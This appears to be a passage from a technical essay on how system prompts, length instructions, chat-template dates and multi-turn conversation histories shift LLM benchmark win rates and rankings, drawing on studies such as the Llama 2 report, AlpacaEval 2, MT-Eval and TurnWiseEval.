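| The candidate's text on the reference side only | −0.2 | 45.0% |

The first three setups are all reasonable, but they measure different things. Using each model's default system prompt suits someone choosing between two products as their developers ship them. Giving both models the same system prompt suits a company that has already written its instructions and wants the model that follows them best. A shared prompt can still favor one model, because that model may have trained on similar text and the other may not have.

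Stored reference answers reflect whatever prompt the reference model was given when it generated them, so a new system prompt changes only the candidate's answers. To compare both models under the same new prompt, the evaluator has to regenerate the reference answers, and the resulting scores are no longer comparable with the published leaderboard.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the system prompt used to generate the reference answers shifts every candidate's score but doesn't change the candidates' expected order. A judge's constant preference for the reference answers has the same effect. The candidates' own system prompts, however, can change the order. For example, if a developer tunes a system prompt for a new model and compares the result with leaderboard entries that had none, the difference in scores may partly reflect the prompt.

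By default, benchmark software can send a system prompt to some models and not others. An early script for generating Arena-Hard answers sends "You are a helpful assistant." to the OpenAI models on its list, but other models get no system message unless the evaluator's configuration supplies one. Such a bland sentence may have little effect on the answers.

### Removing ChatGPT's system prompt

Meta's report *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) tested a one-sided system prompt with human judges. It compared Llama 2-Chat 70B with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) on 1,917 single-turn and 2,256 multi-turn prompts. Three people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle.

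In the main evaluation, Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT had the same system prompt, which Meta had written for Llama 2-Chat. It begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant." and includes instructions not to give harmful, biased or false content and to explain when a question makes no sense. With this prompt, Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, leaving 32.5% for ChatGPT.

Touvron and colleagues then ran a second human evaluation with no system prompt for ChatGPT:

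| Prompts | Llama 2-Chat wins, same prompt on both sides | Llama 2-Chat wins, no prompt for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 44% |
| Single-turn | 36% | nearly 49% |

These percentages count only wins. If ties count as half a win, the 36% becomes about 52%, so the two models were almost level in the main evaluation. Touvron and colleagues give no tie rate for the second evaluation, so the size of the change is uncertain. Counting ties as half, the win rate rose by 8 points, to about 60%, if all the extra wins replaced losses, but by only 4 points, to about 56%, if they all replaced ties. Touvron and colleagues drop ties when GPT-4 is the judge, and by that rule the main result would be 53%.

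If the mix of prompts was the same in both evaluations, the overall and single-turn figures imply that Llama 2-Chat's multi-turn win rate rose only from 36% to about 40%, while its single-turn win rate rose by almost 13 points. This may be because the earlier assistant replies in a longer conversation already show the model what tone and level of detail to use, so it relies less on the system prompt.

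The direction of the change suggests that Meta's text helped ChatGPT. The text closely matches the raters' instructions, which were to choose the better answer, "helpful while also being safe and honest". The system prompt therefore gives a model some of the criteria used to judge its answers. Llama 2-Chat still had the prompt when it was removed for ChatGPT.

Sampling error can't explain an 8-point rise in wins over more than 4,000 prompts. Differences between two rounds of human rating might explain some of it, because raters agreed only moderately on close pairs like this one. The comparison didn't include Llama 2-Chat without a system prompt, so it can't show how the models compare when neither has one. It also varies the system prompt for only one pair of models, so it gives no evidence about rankings.

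In the Llama 2 report, Touvron and colleagues gave the Llama 2-Chat prompt to ChatGPT, PaLM and Falcon, which had no system prompts of their own, but ran the open models MPT and Vicuna with their own shorter default prompts. Vicuna's prompt specifies "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" but does not mention safety, which the raters were told to consider. Llama 2-Chat's results against its five rivals therefore come from two different setups, which could affect the ranking.

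### Asking for more or less detail

Dubois and colleagues measured how much one added sentence could change AlpacaEval 2 scores when the reference answers stayed the same. They told six models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information. They describe these sentences as part of the prompt, so the results concern added instructions in general, whether or not they are in the system prompt.

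| Candidate | Standard: raw | Standard: length-controlled | Concise: raw | Concise: length-controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 41.9% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
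| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 19.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest case because it also wrote the reference answers, so the same model is on both sides of the comparison. Its standard score is 50% by construction. Its win rate against its own stored answers rose to 64.3% when asked for detail and fell to 22.9% when asked for brevity.

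The length correction removed almost all of the gain from detail, which shrank from 14.3 points to 1.6, but a smaller share of the loss from brevity, which shrank from 27.1 points to 8.1. Some of the remaining loss may be deserved, because a shorter answer can leave out things the reader wanted. Some may come from the correction itself, because if nearly all of the concise answers are shorter than the reference answers, the regression has to extrapolate to equal lengths. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues raised the same problem for candidates that are always longer.

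When all six models received the same instruction, the only change in the raw ranking was that Claude 2.1 passed GPT-4-0613 under the instruction to be detailed. The two had started 0.1 points apart. The length-controlled ranking was slightly less stable. Under the instruction to be concise, Mixtral rose from fourth to second because its length-controlled score barely moved, while those of GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1 fell by 7 to 9 points. Length control therefore made the scores less sensitive to the prompt but did not make the ranking more stable, at least in this small group.

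Giving candidates different instructions distorts the comparison more. GPT-4-0613 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by 10.9 points on the standard length-controlled score. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 22.0% when told to be detailed, slightly more than GPT-4-0613 scores when told to be concise. Claude 2.1 can also close its 4.9-point gap with GPT-4-0613 if only Claude is told to give more detail.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar weakness with numerical limits. Researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey length limits placed before the user's request, such as "Answer the following instruction using 80 words or less". When they tightened or relaxed the limits, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 23% to 29%.

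Without a length instruction, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 22.9% and the newly trained version scored 26.5%. An evaluator who chose the worst limit would conclude that the training had not improved the model. With the best limit, the apparent gain would be about 6 points, of which 2.5 come from the limit.

### The same text can affect two models differently

Giving both models the same system prompt makes the comparison fair only in that their inputs match. Models differ in how well they follow instructions, so the same prompt can affect their scores differently.

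In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) added "be concise" to the prompts of five small models on grade-school mathematics problems. Answers became 23% shorter on average with Llama 3.2 3B, 18% shorter with Gemma 2 2B and 14% shorter with Qwen2.5 3B, but only about 1% shorter with two models specialized for mathematics. Accuracy changed by little more than a point at most. The study did not test preferences, but a judge that favors long answers would penalize Llama for following the instruction and hardly affect the mathematics models.

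Whether obeying an instruction raises a model's win rate depends on the scoring. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also introduced a version of AlpacaEval in which each of 802 prompts starts with a word limit. For each prompt, the reference answer was the shortest of three strong models' answers, and its length set the limit. A candidate that exceeded the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, a judge compared the two answers without seeing the limit.

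| Candidate | Standard length-controlled win rate | Answers over the word limit | Win rate with word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 50.0% | 46.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 10.2% | 38.5% |

Llama 3 70B trailed GPT-4 Turbo by almost 16 points on the standard benchmark and led it by almost 9 on the new one. The reversal comes from the automatic losses for answers over the limit. Among answers that kept to the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 55% and Llama 3 about 43%. These figures only roughly indicate the models' relative quality, because the two models kept to the limit on different prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo may have done so mainly on easier ones. The new benchmark also uses new reference answers, so the whole change can't be attributed to the instruction.

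A system prompt can help one model and hurt another. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps changing the requirements for an answer, such as its length, format or tone. Rule-based programs check most requirements, and GPT-4.1 judges the rest. The dialogue ends after three failed turns in a row. The standard setup includes a system prompt that explains the task, and Jia and colleagues removed it for a random sample of 50 dialogues. The table gives the average share of turns on which a model met every requirement.

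| Model | With system prompt | Without | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% | +9.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% | +3.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.7% | 37.5% | −1.9 points |

The three models stay in the same order with the prompt, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Llama 4 Maverick grows from 14.7 to 25.8 points. If two closely matched models reacted this differently, they would swap ranks. The sample is small, and Jia and colleagues report no margins of error, so the changes for DeepSeek and Llama 4 could be due to chance. The scores are pass rates, which don't show how a judge would compare the answers with a reference.

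Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that any sensible system prompt raises all candidates' scores equally. An evaluator can check this by scoring each candidate with and without the prompt. If the change in score varies widely between candidates, the ranking depends on the prompt as well as the models.

### What a chat template adds unasked

An evaluator who leaves the system prompt empty may still send one. Many open models come with a chat template that adds text before the user's message, often including today's date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, studied six such models from five developers:

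| Model | Date that its template adds |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Date of the run |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 July 2024, unless the caller supplies another |
| SmolLM3 3B | Date of the run, unless the system message contains an override code |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Date of the run, in a default system message |
| Mistral Small 24B | Date of the run, in a default system message |
| gpt-oss-20B | Date of the run |

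All six templates also state the model's knowledge cutoff. The Llama templates, for instance, give it as December 2023 on the line directly above the date.

These differences complicate the simplest test of a system prompt, which is to run a model with and without it. With Granite or Mistral, the evaluator's text replaces the default message, so the test compares two system prompts and also removes the date. With Llama, the date stays and the evaluator's text is added to it. Even when an evaluator gives neither model a system prompt, the two models can therefore receive different hidden default texts.

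Zahran and colleagues examined the code of eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards in August 2026. None of them fixes the date by default, and few keep a copy of the final prompt:

| Who applies the chat template | Tools | Copy of the final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, by default | HELM, lighteval, OpenCompass, EvalPlus, BigCodeBench | HELM and lighteval in a cache, lighteval also in saved details on request |
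| The tool, if the evaluator chooses | lm-evaluation-harness, Open LLM Leaderboard v2, AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-Math | lm-evaluation-harness on request, Open LLM Leaderboard in restricted logs |
| The model provider's server | Arena-Hard-Auto, OpenAI simple-evals | None |

AlpacaEval uses a local model's own template only if the configuration file specifies it. Its other local-model configurations use their own prompt formats, which contain no date. Two teams can therefore run the same weights on AlpacaEval with quite different text around each instruction. Arena-Hard normally sends its prompts to a server that applies the template, so the evaluator neither controls nor records any date the server adds. Stored reference answers from commercial models have the same uncertainty, because the provider may have added text to the prompt that nobody outside the company saw.

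In the Open LLM Leaderboard's logs for Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt gives the date as 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September, because the template had fallen back on a fixed date.

Zahran and colleagues found 16 accepted conference papers that used a model whose template inserts the current date. None of the papers reports the date in its prompts, although 13 name the type of graphics processor and 10 give a decoding temperature or say that decoding was greedy.

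### How much a date changes

Zahran and colleagues ran the six models on 96 test items from each of four benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and changed only the date between runs. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer, so any difference between runs came from the date.

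The test used nine dates between 2024 and 2026, which form 36 pairs. Changing from one date to another switched a median of 6.6% of items between correct and incorrect across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and 23.7% in the most sensitive combination. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about the same as changing how many prompts the computer processed at once.

The wording of the answers changed much more often than their correctness:

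| Model | Answers that were not identical | Items that switched between correct and incorrect | Average difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 68% | 15.9% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81% | 9.5% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 8.0% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 6.3% | 12% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 69% | 5.9% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38% | 2.7% | 5% |

Most of these changes don't affect scores on a test with an answer key, but any of them may affect a judge's comparison of two answers. Zahran and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 to compare each model's IFEval answers under a baseline date with the same model's answers under two other plausible dates. GPT-5.4 judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. When the answers differed, it picked a winner in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the model tested. It never picked one in 12 control comparisons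 between identical answers.

These figures show that a judge can detect small changes in wording, but not that 61% to 73% of AlpacaEval verdicts would change with the date. AlpacaEval would compare both versions of an answer with the same stored reference answer, and if one version clearly beats the reference, the other probably does too. The experiment also does not compare answers that differ for another reason, such as a new random sample from the same prompt. GPT-5.4 might name a winner between those just as often.

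### Why the average can stay almost still

In the same tests, overall accuracy changed much less than the results on individual items. The median change in accuracy between two dates was 2.3 percentage points, and the largest average change for any model and benchmark was 5.0. SmolLM3's answers to 20.5% of the programming items switched between right and wrong, but its score changed by only 3.5 points.

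The reason applies equally to win rates. Let g be the share of prompts on which a change of prompt turns a loss into a win, and h the share on which it turns a win into a loss. Ignoring ties:

verdicts that change = g + h

change in win rate = g − h

If changing the system prompt turns 10% of verdicts from losses into wins and another 10% from wins into losses, a fifth of all verdicts change but the win rate stays the same. In practice, gains and losses differ a little by chance. If n verdicts change and each is equally likely to go either way, the difference is typically about √n prompts.

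This model fits the date study well. At a switch rate of 6.6%, about 6.3 of the 96 items switch. If each switch were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, gains and losses would differ by about 2 items on average, or 2.1 percentage points. Zahran and colleagues observed 2.3 points. For SmolLM3's programming items, the same calculation gives 3.7 points, compared with the observed 3.5. Plausible dates therefore seem mostly to add noise to accuracy, and none caused a statistically significant loss compared with the baseline date.

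A longer benchmark reduces this noise. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a change in 20% of the verdicts would affect 161 prompts. If those changes went in random directions, the number of wins would typically shift by about 13, or 1.6 points of win rate. That is still enough to reverse the ranking of two candidates that are a point apart, and using the same date for both would not prevent it, because each model reacts to a date differently.

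By contrast, a prompt with a consistent effect shifts the win rate in one direction, and a longer benchmark would only measure that shift more precisely. If two thirds of the same 161 changes favoured the candidate, its win rate would rise by 6.7 points. Instructions about length have a consistent effect, and Meta's system prompt for ChatGPT apparently did too.

Even a date can have a consistent effect if it is strange enough. Zahran and colleagues searched all years from 0 to 9999 for the dates that disrupted each model most. With a date in the year 3846, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on the knowledge questions, often refusing to answer because it treated the date as nonsensical. On IFEval, the judge compared answers generated with such dates against the baseline answers. It preferred the baseline in 83% of its clear verdicts for Llama 3.2 3B and 85% for Llama 3.1 8B, but showed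 no significant preference either way for the other four models.

No ordinary evaluation would use a date like that, but choosing among plausible dates can also be a problem. When Zahran and colleagues added the 2024–2026 dates that shifted each model's output most, the best and worst accuracy scores differed by a median of 6.2 points, and by as much as 24 points for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval. Someone who reran a benchmark on several days and published only the best result would report a score inflated by noise that otherwise cancels out.

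Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, saving it with the results and reporting it. This makes a run repeatable, but the score is still specific to that date. For a close comparison, an evaluator could run each candidate under several dates chosen in advance and average the win rates. This would also show how much of the gap between two candidates depends on the date.

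## How earlier turns and the choice of comparison change multi-turn scores

In a long conversation, most of the text a model reads before it answers may come from earlier messages, including assistant replies, rather than from the system prompt. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the candidate model, another model, or both will write the earlier assistant turns. The evaluator also has to decide whether the judge will compare the last answer, the answer at each turn, or the whole conversation.

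Many studies of how earlier turns affect answers report accuracy or grades out of ten, which can't be converted into win rates. If earlier turns make the candidate's answers and the reference answers worse by the same amount, the candidate's accuracy falls but its win rate stays the same.

### One mistake under two kinds of history

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. In one mathematics question, the model must first find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then find an x that makes f(x) equal to 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a correct first answer also solves the second turn.

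Suppose a candidate miscalculates f(2) as 4. In MT-Bench, each model's history contains its own answers, so the mistake is still there when the candidate gets the second question. If it relies on its earlier answer, it will rule out x = 2, the only real solution, and get both questions wrong. With a fixed history containing the correct first answer, the same candidate could take the solution from that history without being able to calculate it.

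A fixed history also makes the candidate continue from another model's responses. Another MT-Bench question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite of "your previous response" in which every sentence starts with the letter A. If the benchmark supplied the first post, the candidate would be rewriting text it hadn't written, and the style of that text might differ from its own.

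The two kinds of history can rank candidates differently. Let r be the chance that a candidate's first answer is right. With a self-generated history:

win rate on the second turn = r × (win rate after a right answer) + (1 − r) × (win rate after a wrong answer)

In this made-up example, the fixed history always contains a right first answer:

| Candidate | First answer right | Win rate after a right answer | Win rate after a wrong answer | Self-generated history | Fixed history |
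|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 55% | 20% | 51.5% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 20% | 48.0% | 60% |

Model A scores higher when each model continues from its own earlier answers, because it makes fewer early mistakes. With a fixed history, B scores higher because it handles the second question better. Self-generated histories are closer to what a user of each model would experience, while a fixed history isolates skill at the last turn.

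Self-generated histories work only if the user's next message suits what the candidate has just written. The second questions in MT-Bench are general enough to follow most first answers, but a real user's complaint about line 12 of a program makes sense only after the program that prompted it.

### What the judge compares

When each model continues from its own first answer, comparing two models on an MT-Bench item involves two questions and four answers. Zheng and colleagues first gave the judge, GPT-4, each turn in a separate prompt, but it sometimes struggled to find the earlier answer that the second question referred to. They then put both complete conversations in one prompt and told the judge to focus on the second question, which greatly reduced the problem.

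The pairwise prompt printed in Zheng and colleagues' appendix doesn't include the instruction to focus on the second answer. It tells the judge to choose the assistant that follows the instructions and answers the question better. The instruction appears instead in another of their prompts, for grading a single conversation against a worked solution. An evaluator who copies the printed pairwise prompt may therefore give the first turn more weight than Zheng and colleagues intended.

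When judging pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes for both the first and the second turn, so the longer context did not noticeably reduce agreement. But the usual MT-Bench score averages the grades of all 160 answers, half of which have no history, so it dilutes any effect of earlier turns.

Some studies judge each conversation as a whole. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), a paper on training models for multi-turn dialogue, uses GPT-4 to pick the more helpful of two dialogues. This gives a win rate but leaves the judge to weigh early mistakes against a good ending.

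If people or a judge choose a winner at every turn, the evaluator decides how to combine the choices. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares several rules for combining crowdworkers' choices between two chatbots' replies. If one model wins x turns of a conversation and the other wins y, the linear rule gives the first model a score of x / (x + y) and the squared rule gives it x² / (x² + y²). Under a winner-takes-all rule, the model that wins more turns wins the whole conversation.

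Take a made-up model that wins two conversations by three turns to two and loses a third by five turns to none:

| Rule | First conversation | Second conversation | Third conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Squared | 69% | 69% | 0% | 46% |
| Winner takes all | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

With the same choices, the model loses the comparison under the first two rules and wins it under the third. In the crowdworker study, the chatbot BlenderBot 3B typically had higher win rates under winner-takes-all than when every turn counted separately. Leaving out the opening of the conversation also tended to raise its win rates.

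### Histories that the benchmark supplies

*WildBench* takes its tasks from logs of real conversations with chatbots. It keeps up to four earlier turns, including the chatbot's replies, and each model answers only the last user message. Prompts average 3,402 characters, of which the last message makes up only 979. The judge reads the shared history once, followed by the two final answers and a checklist for the task, so it judges only the final answers.

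Using the recorded history ensures that the user's last message fits the conversation, but it also means that every candidate continues a conversation another chatbot began. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the chatbots in the logs, and it also serves as WildBench's judge and generates one of its three sets of reference answers. If models are better at continuing text from their own family, some recorded histories could favour GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers. Readers can't detect such an advantage from WildBench's scores alone.

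Other benchmarks supply only part of the history. For six of its tasks, *MT-Bench-101* (2024) provides the first exchange, and the candidate starts at the second turn. One of these tasks tests self-correction, so the candidate is asked about a first answer it did not write.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues used histories from both of the main rivals. People collected the multi-turn prompts in four ways:

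- They talked to ChatGPT throughout.
- They talked to Llama 2-Chat throughout.
- They saw a reply from each model at every turn and continued with the better one.
- They alternated between the two models from turn to turn.

This arrangement gives neither model the advantage of always continuing from its own replies. It is less fair to other models, such as Falcon, whose replies appear in none of these histories. Separate win rates for the four kinds of history would show whether a model does better after its own replies.

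In the human evaluation, Touvron and colleagues found no trend in Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT as the number of turns increased. Long conversations could still have been harder, since both models answered after the same history and a shared decline would not show in the win rate. The result may also depend on the system prompts, since removing ChatGPT's system prompt changed single-turn results more than multi-turn results.

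### Supplied and self-generated histories on the same questions

In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of history directly. Their benchmark has 168 dialogues with 1,170 turns. GPT-4 grades most answers from 1 to 10, and simple rules score the rest on the same scale, so the results are grades and accuracy scores rather than win rates.

In the main evaluation, each model continued from its own earlier answers. For five models, Kwan and colleagues also ran a version that replaced those answers with GPT-4 answers that people had checked. The table covers refinement tasks, in which the user adds a constraint at each turn, and recollection tasks, in which the model has to recall something from the first turn.

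| Model | Refinement, own history | Refinement, supplied history | Recollection, own history | Recollection, supplied history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.85 | 7.86 | 9.71 | 9.89 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.77 | 7.17 | 3.21 | 7.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.58 | 7.38 | 5.25 | 7.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.37 | 7.15 | 4.64 | 7.32 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.11 | 6.95 | 4.43 | 7.00 |

The supplied history raised every score, but by different amounts. On refinement, Mixtral scored higher than Mistral 7B when each model used its own history, but lower when both used the supplied one. On recollection, the four open models were 2.04 points apart with their own histories and 0.32 points apart with the supplied one. A fixed history of good answers can therefore hide differences in how well models keep a conversation on track.

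The recollection scores should be treated with some caution, because Mixtral scores 3.21 with its own history in this comparison but 6.17 in the paper's main results. The difference may arise because this comparison covers only one of the two recollection tasks. The refinement scores match the main results.

In a third type of task, where the user asks unrelated questions about the same document, the supplied history raised scores by at most 0.17 points. Earlier answers matter less when later questions don't build on them.

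Kwan and colleagues give two reasons for the improvements. A supplied history contains fewer errors to carry forward, and its answers also serve as examples of what the user wants. They cite GPT-4's tiny gain as support for the first reason, because GPT-4 makes few errors. But GPT-4 also wrote the supplied answers, so the supplied history was probably similar to the one it generated during the test.

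Another experiment gives better evidence that errors carry forward. Models classified documents after a history of labelled documents. Vicuna 13B was right 75% of the time with no history, 81% after correct labels and 45% after random ones. With random labels, its accuracy fell from 62% at the fifth turn to 28% at the tenth. GPT-4 was more robust, but its accuracy still fell from 93% with no history to 82% at the tenth turn.

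Kwan and colleagues also compared multi-turn scores with scores on equivalent single messages. Llama 2 Chat 13B led Vicuna 13B by 7.55 to 7.10 on single messages but trailed it by 5.47 to 6.45 in conversations. All the models had the same system prompt and used greedy decoding, so neither explains the reversal.

### AlpacaEval prompts after related turns

TurnWiseEval, a benchmark Graf and colleagues introduced in March 2026, measures the effect of earlier turns as a win rate. It places AlpacaEval prompts at the end of conversations with up to eight user turns. A language model wrote the earlier user messages, which are on the same topic but can each be understood alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the earlier assistant replies, so every model tested gets the same history.

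The judge, GPT-4.1, then compares each candidate's final answer with one of two other answers. In the absolute comparison, the other answer is GPT-4 Turbo's response to the same prompt without the earlier turns, and the score is a length-controlled win rate. In the self-comparison, it is the candidate's own response without the earlier turns, and the score is a plain win rate. A self-comparison score below 50% means that the judge usually prefers the answer the candidate gives without the earlier turns.

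The table sets both scores beside the AlpacaEval 2 scores given earlier, with the changes also in logits.

| Candidate | AlpacaEval 2 | Absolute comparison | Change (logits) | Self-comparison | Lead over own single-turn answer (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | −0.42 | 40.2% | −0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | −0.10 | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% | −0.06 | 42.0% | −0.32 |
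| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6% | 67.7% | −0.09 | 48.5% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0% | 68.2% | +0.01 | 41.1% | −0.36 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% | −0.31 | 34.0% | −0.66 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | −0.03 | 53.2% | +0.13 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2% | 36.8% | −0.23 | 38.9% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7% | 26.3% | −0.07 | 36.5% | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% | +0.17 | 40.2% | −0.40 |

The earlier turns changed the absolute scores more than the ranking. GPT-5 Chat's lead over GPT-4.1 fell from 5.1 points to 1.0, but only two pairs of models changed places, and both were already nearly tied. The two rankings have a Kendall's tau of .91.

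If the Bradley-Terry model held and both comparisons were scored the same way, the two logit columns would match apart from noise. They nearly match for GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.2. For GPT-4.1, earlier turns seem to have almost no effect in the absolute comparison, but its multi-turn answers clearly lose to its single-turn answers.

Length could explain part of this difference, because only the absolute comparison corrects for it. In an example conversation from Graf and colleagues, the earlier assistant reply is one plain paragraph. If GPT-4.1 imitates such replies, its final answers may become shorter, which would lower its win rate without length correction. Non-transitive preferences could also contribute to the difference. Graf and colleagues attribute self-comparison scores below 50% to weaker multi-turn performance, but ruling out a change in length as the cause would require a length-controlled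 self-comparison.

The self-comparison does not rank models by quality. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 Chat both score 40.2%, although GPT-5 Chat's answers are far better in the absolute comparison. One advantage is that GPT-4.1's preference for its own writing should largely cancel out when it judges two of its own answers.

In the results that Graf and colleagues plot by conversation length, models' absolute win rates fall as the number of turns grows. Touvron and colleagues found no such trend for Llama 2-Chat, and the choice of opponent may partly explain the difference. In Llama 2's evaluation, both models answered after the same conversation history, while TurnWiseEval's reference answers are always generated without any history. If longer conversations make all models' answers worse, the win rate therefore falls only in TurnWiseEval.

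### Training on longer conversations

Graf and colleagues also tested whether multi-turn training data improves these scores, using Olmo 3 7B. Their method, TurnWiseData, takes a single user prompt and has GPT-4.1 write related questions or paraphrases, which become the earlier user turns. The original prompt comes last. They compared this with adding "self-talk", in which a language model also plays the user and responds to the previous answer.

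They added the data during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, and during preference training with DPO. In a control, they cut each added conversation down to one user turn. "Mixed" in the table means a mixture of TurnWiseData and self-talk.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Absolute comparison | AlpacaEval 2 | Self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 10.0% | 23.9% | 30.1% |
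| SFT + 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 24.1% | 25.1% | 42.9% |
| SFT + 10,000 mixed conversations | 20.7% | 25.6% | 41.9% |
| SFT + the same mixed data, cut to one turn | 16.9% | 25.5% | 40.2% |
| DPO, no multi-turn data | 37.4% | 42.8% | 35.0% |
| DPO + 10,000 mixed conversations | 38.7% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| DPO + the same mixed data, cut to one turn | 38.6% | 50.1% | 38.9% |
| DPO + 20,000 mixed conversations | 43.4% | 44.7% | 44.2% |

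Adding 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations during SFT raised the absolute multi-turn score by 14.1 points but the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.2, so testing only on single-turn prompts would have missed most of the change. The extra training also lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 76.7% on the instruction test IFEval and from 66.7% to 61.4% on the knowledge test MMLU. Adding the data during DPO had little effect on either.

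Most of the gain in SFT did not depend on having several turns. The one-turn version of the mixed data produced 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained on the self-comparison and 6.9 of the 10.7 gained on the absolute comparison, though Graf and colleagues correctly say that the one-turn data cannot account for all the improvement.

In the DPO results, which training recipe looks better depends on whether the test is single-turn or multi-turn. The version trained on one-turn data beats the version with 20,000 mixed conversations by 5.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but loses to it by 4.8 points on the absolute multi-turn comparison. The two versions also differ in the amount of added data, so the number of turns may not be the only cause.

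To check whether the scores depended on good earlier replies, Graf and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo's turns with turns from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they reran six versions of Olmo 3 7B, no score moved by more than 2.0 points. They say the rankings held, which is true of the absolute comparison, but in the self-comparison the top two versions swapped places. The DPO version with 20,000 conversations fell from 44.2% to 42.7%, and the corresponding SFT version rose from 42.7% to 43.0%.

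Chance could easily explain that swap, because a plain win rate near 43% on about 800 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. But the test is narrow, because all six versions come from the same base model and GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies are weaker but usually competent. The result is weak evidence about histories that contain serious mistakes or that candidates write themselves.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

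The last message in TurnWiseEval is a complete request, so a candidate can answer it well while ignoring everything before it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case in which the user reveals a request bit by bit. They split 600 instructions into pieces. GPT-4o mini, playing the user, first states the general aim and then reveals at most one more piece per turn. The tested model's own replies stay in the history.

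Across fifteen models and six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarizing documents, giving the instruction in stages lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving it all at once. This is a relative drop in task scores, mostly accuracy, not a 39-point drop in win rate.

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could itself make it harder. To test this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop.

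Another test gave the model all the information in the last message while keeping the earlier conversation. These are the scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns | Several turns, then all pieces repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

Repeating all the pieces at the end recovered 17.5 points for GPT-4o, but its score was still 14.3 points lower than when it received the same pieces in a fresh conversation. Forgotten or scattered information can't fully explain the remaining gap, because the last message contains all the pieces. Laban and colleagues found that models often fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a solution too early and then build on it in later turns.

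The drop did not appear in translation, where each turn added two sentences to a document. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did about as well as they did with the full text. A model can translate each part separately, and a new sentence rarely makes the earlier translation wrong. This difference between tasks may also explain why the earlier turns in TurnWiseEval had fairly small effects.

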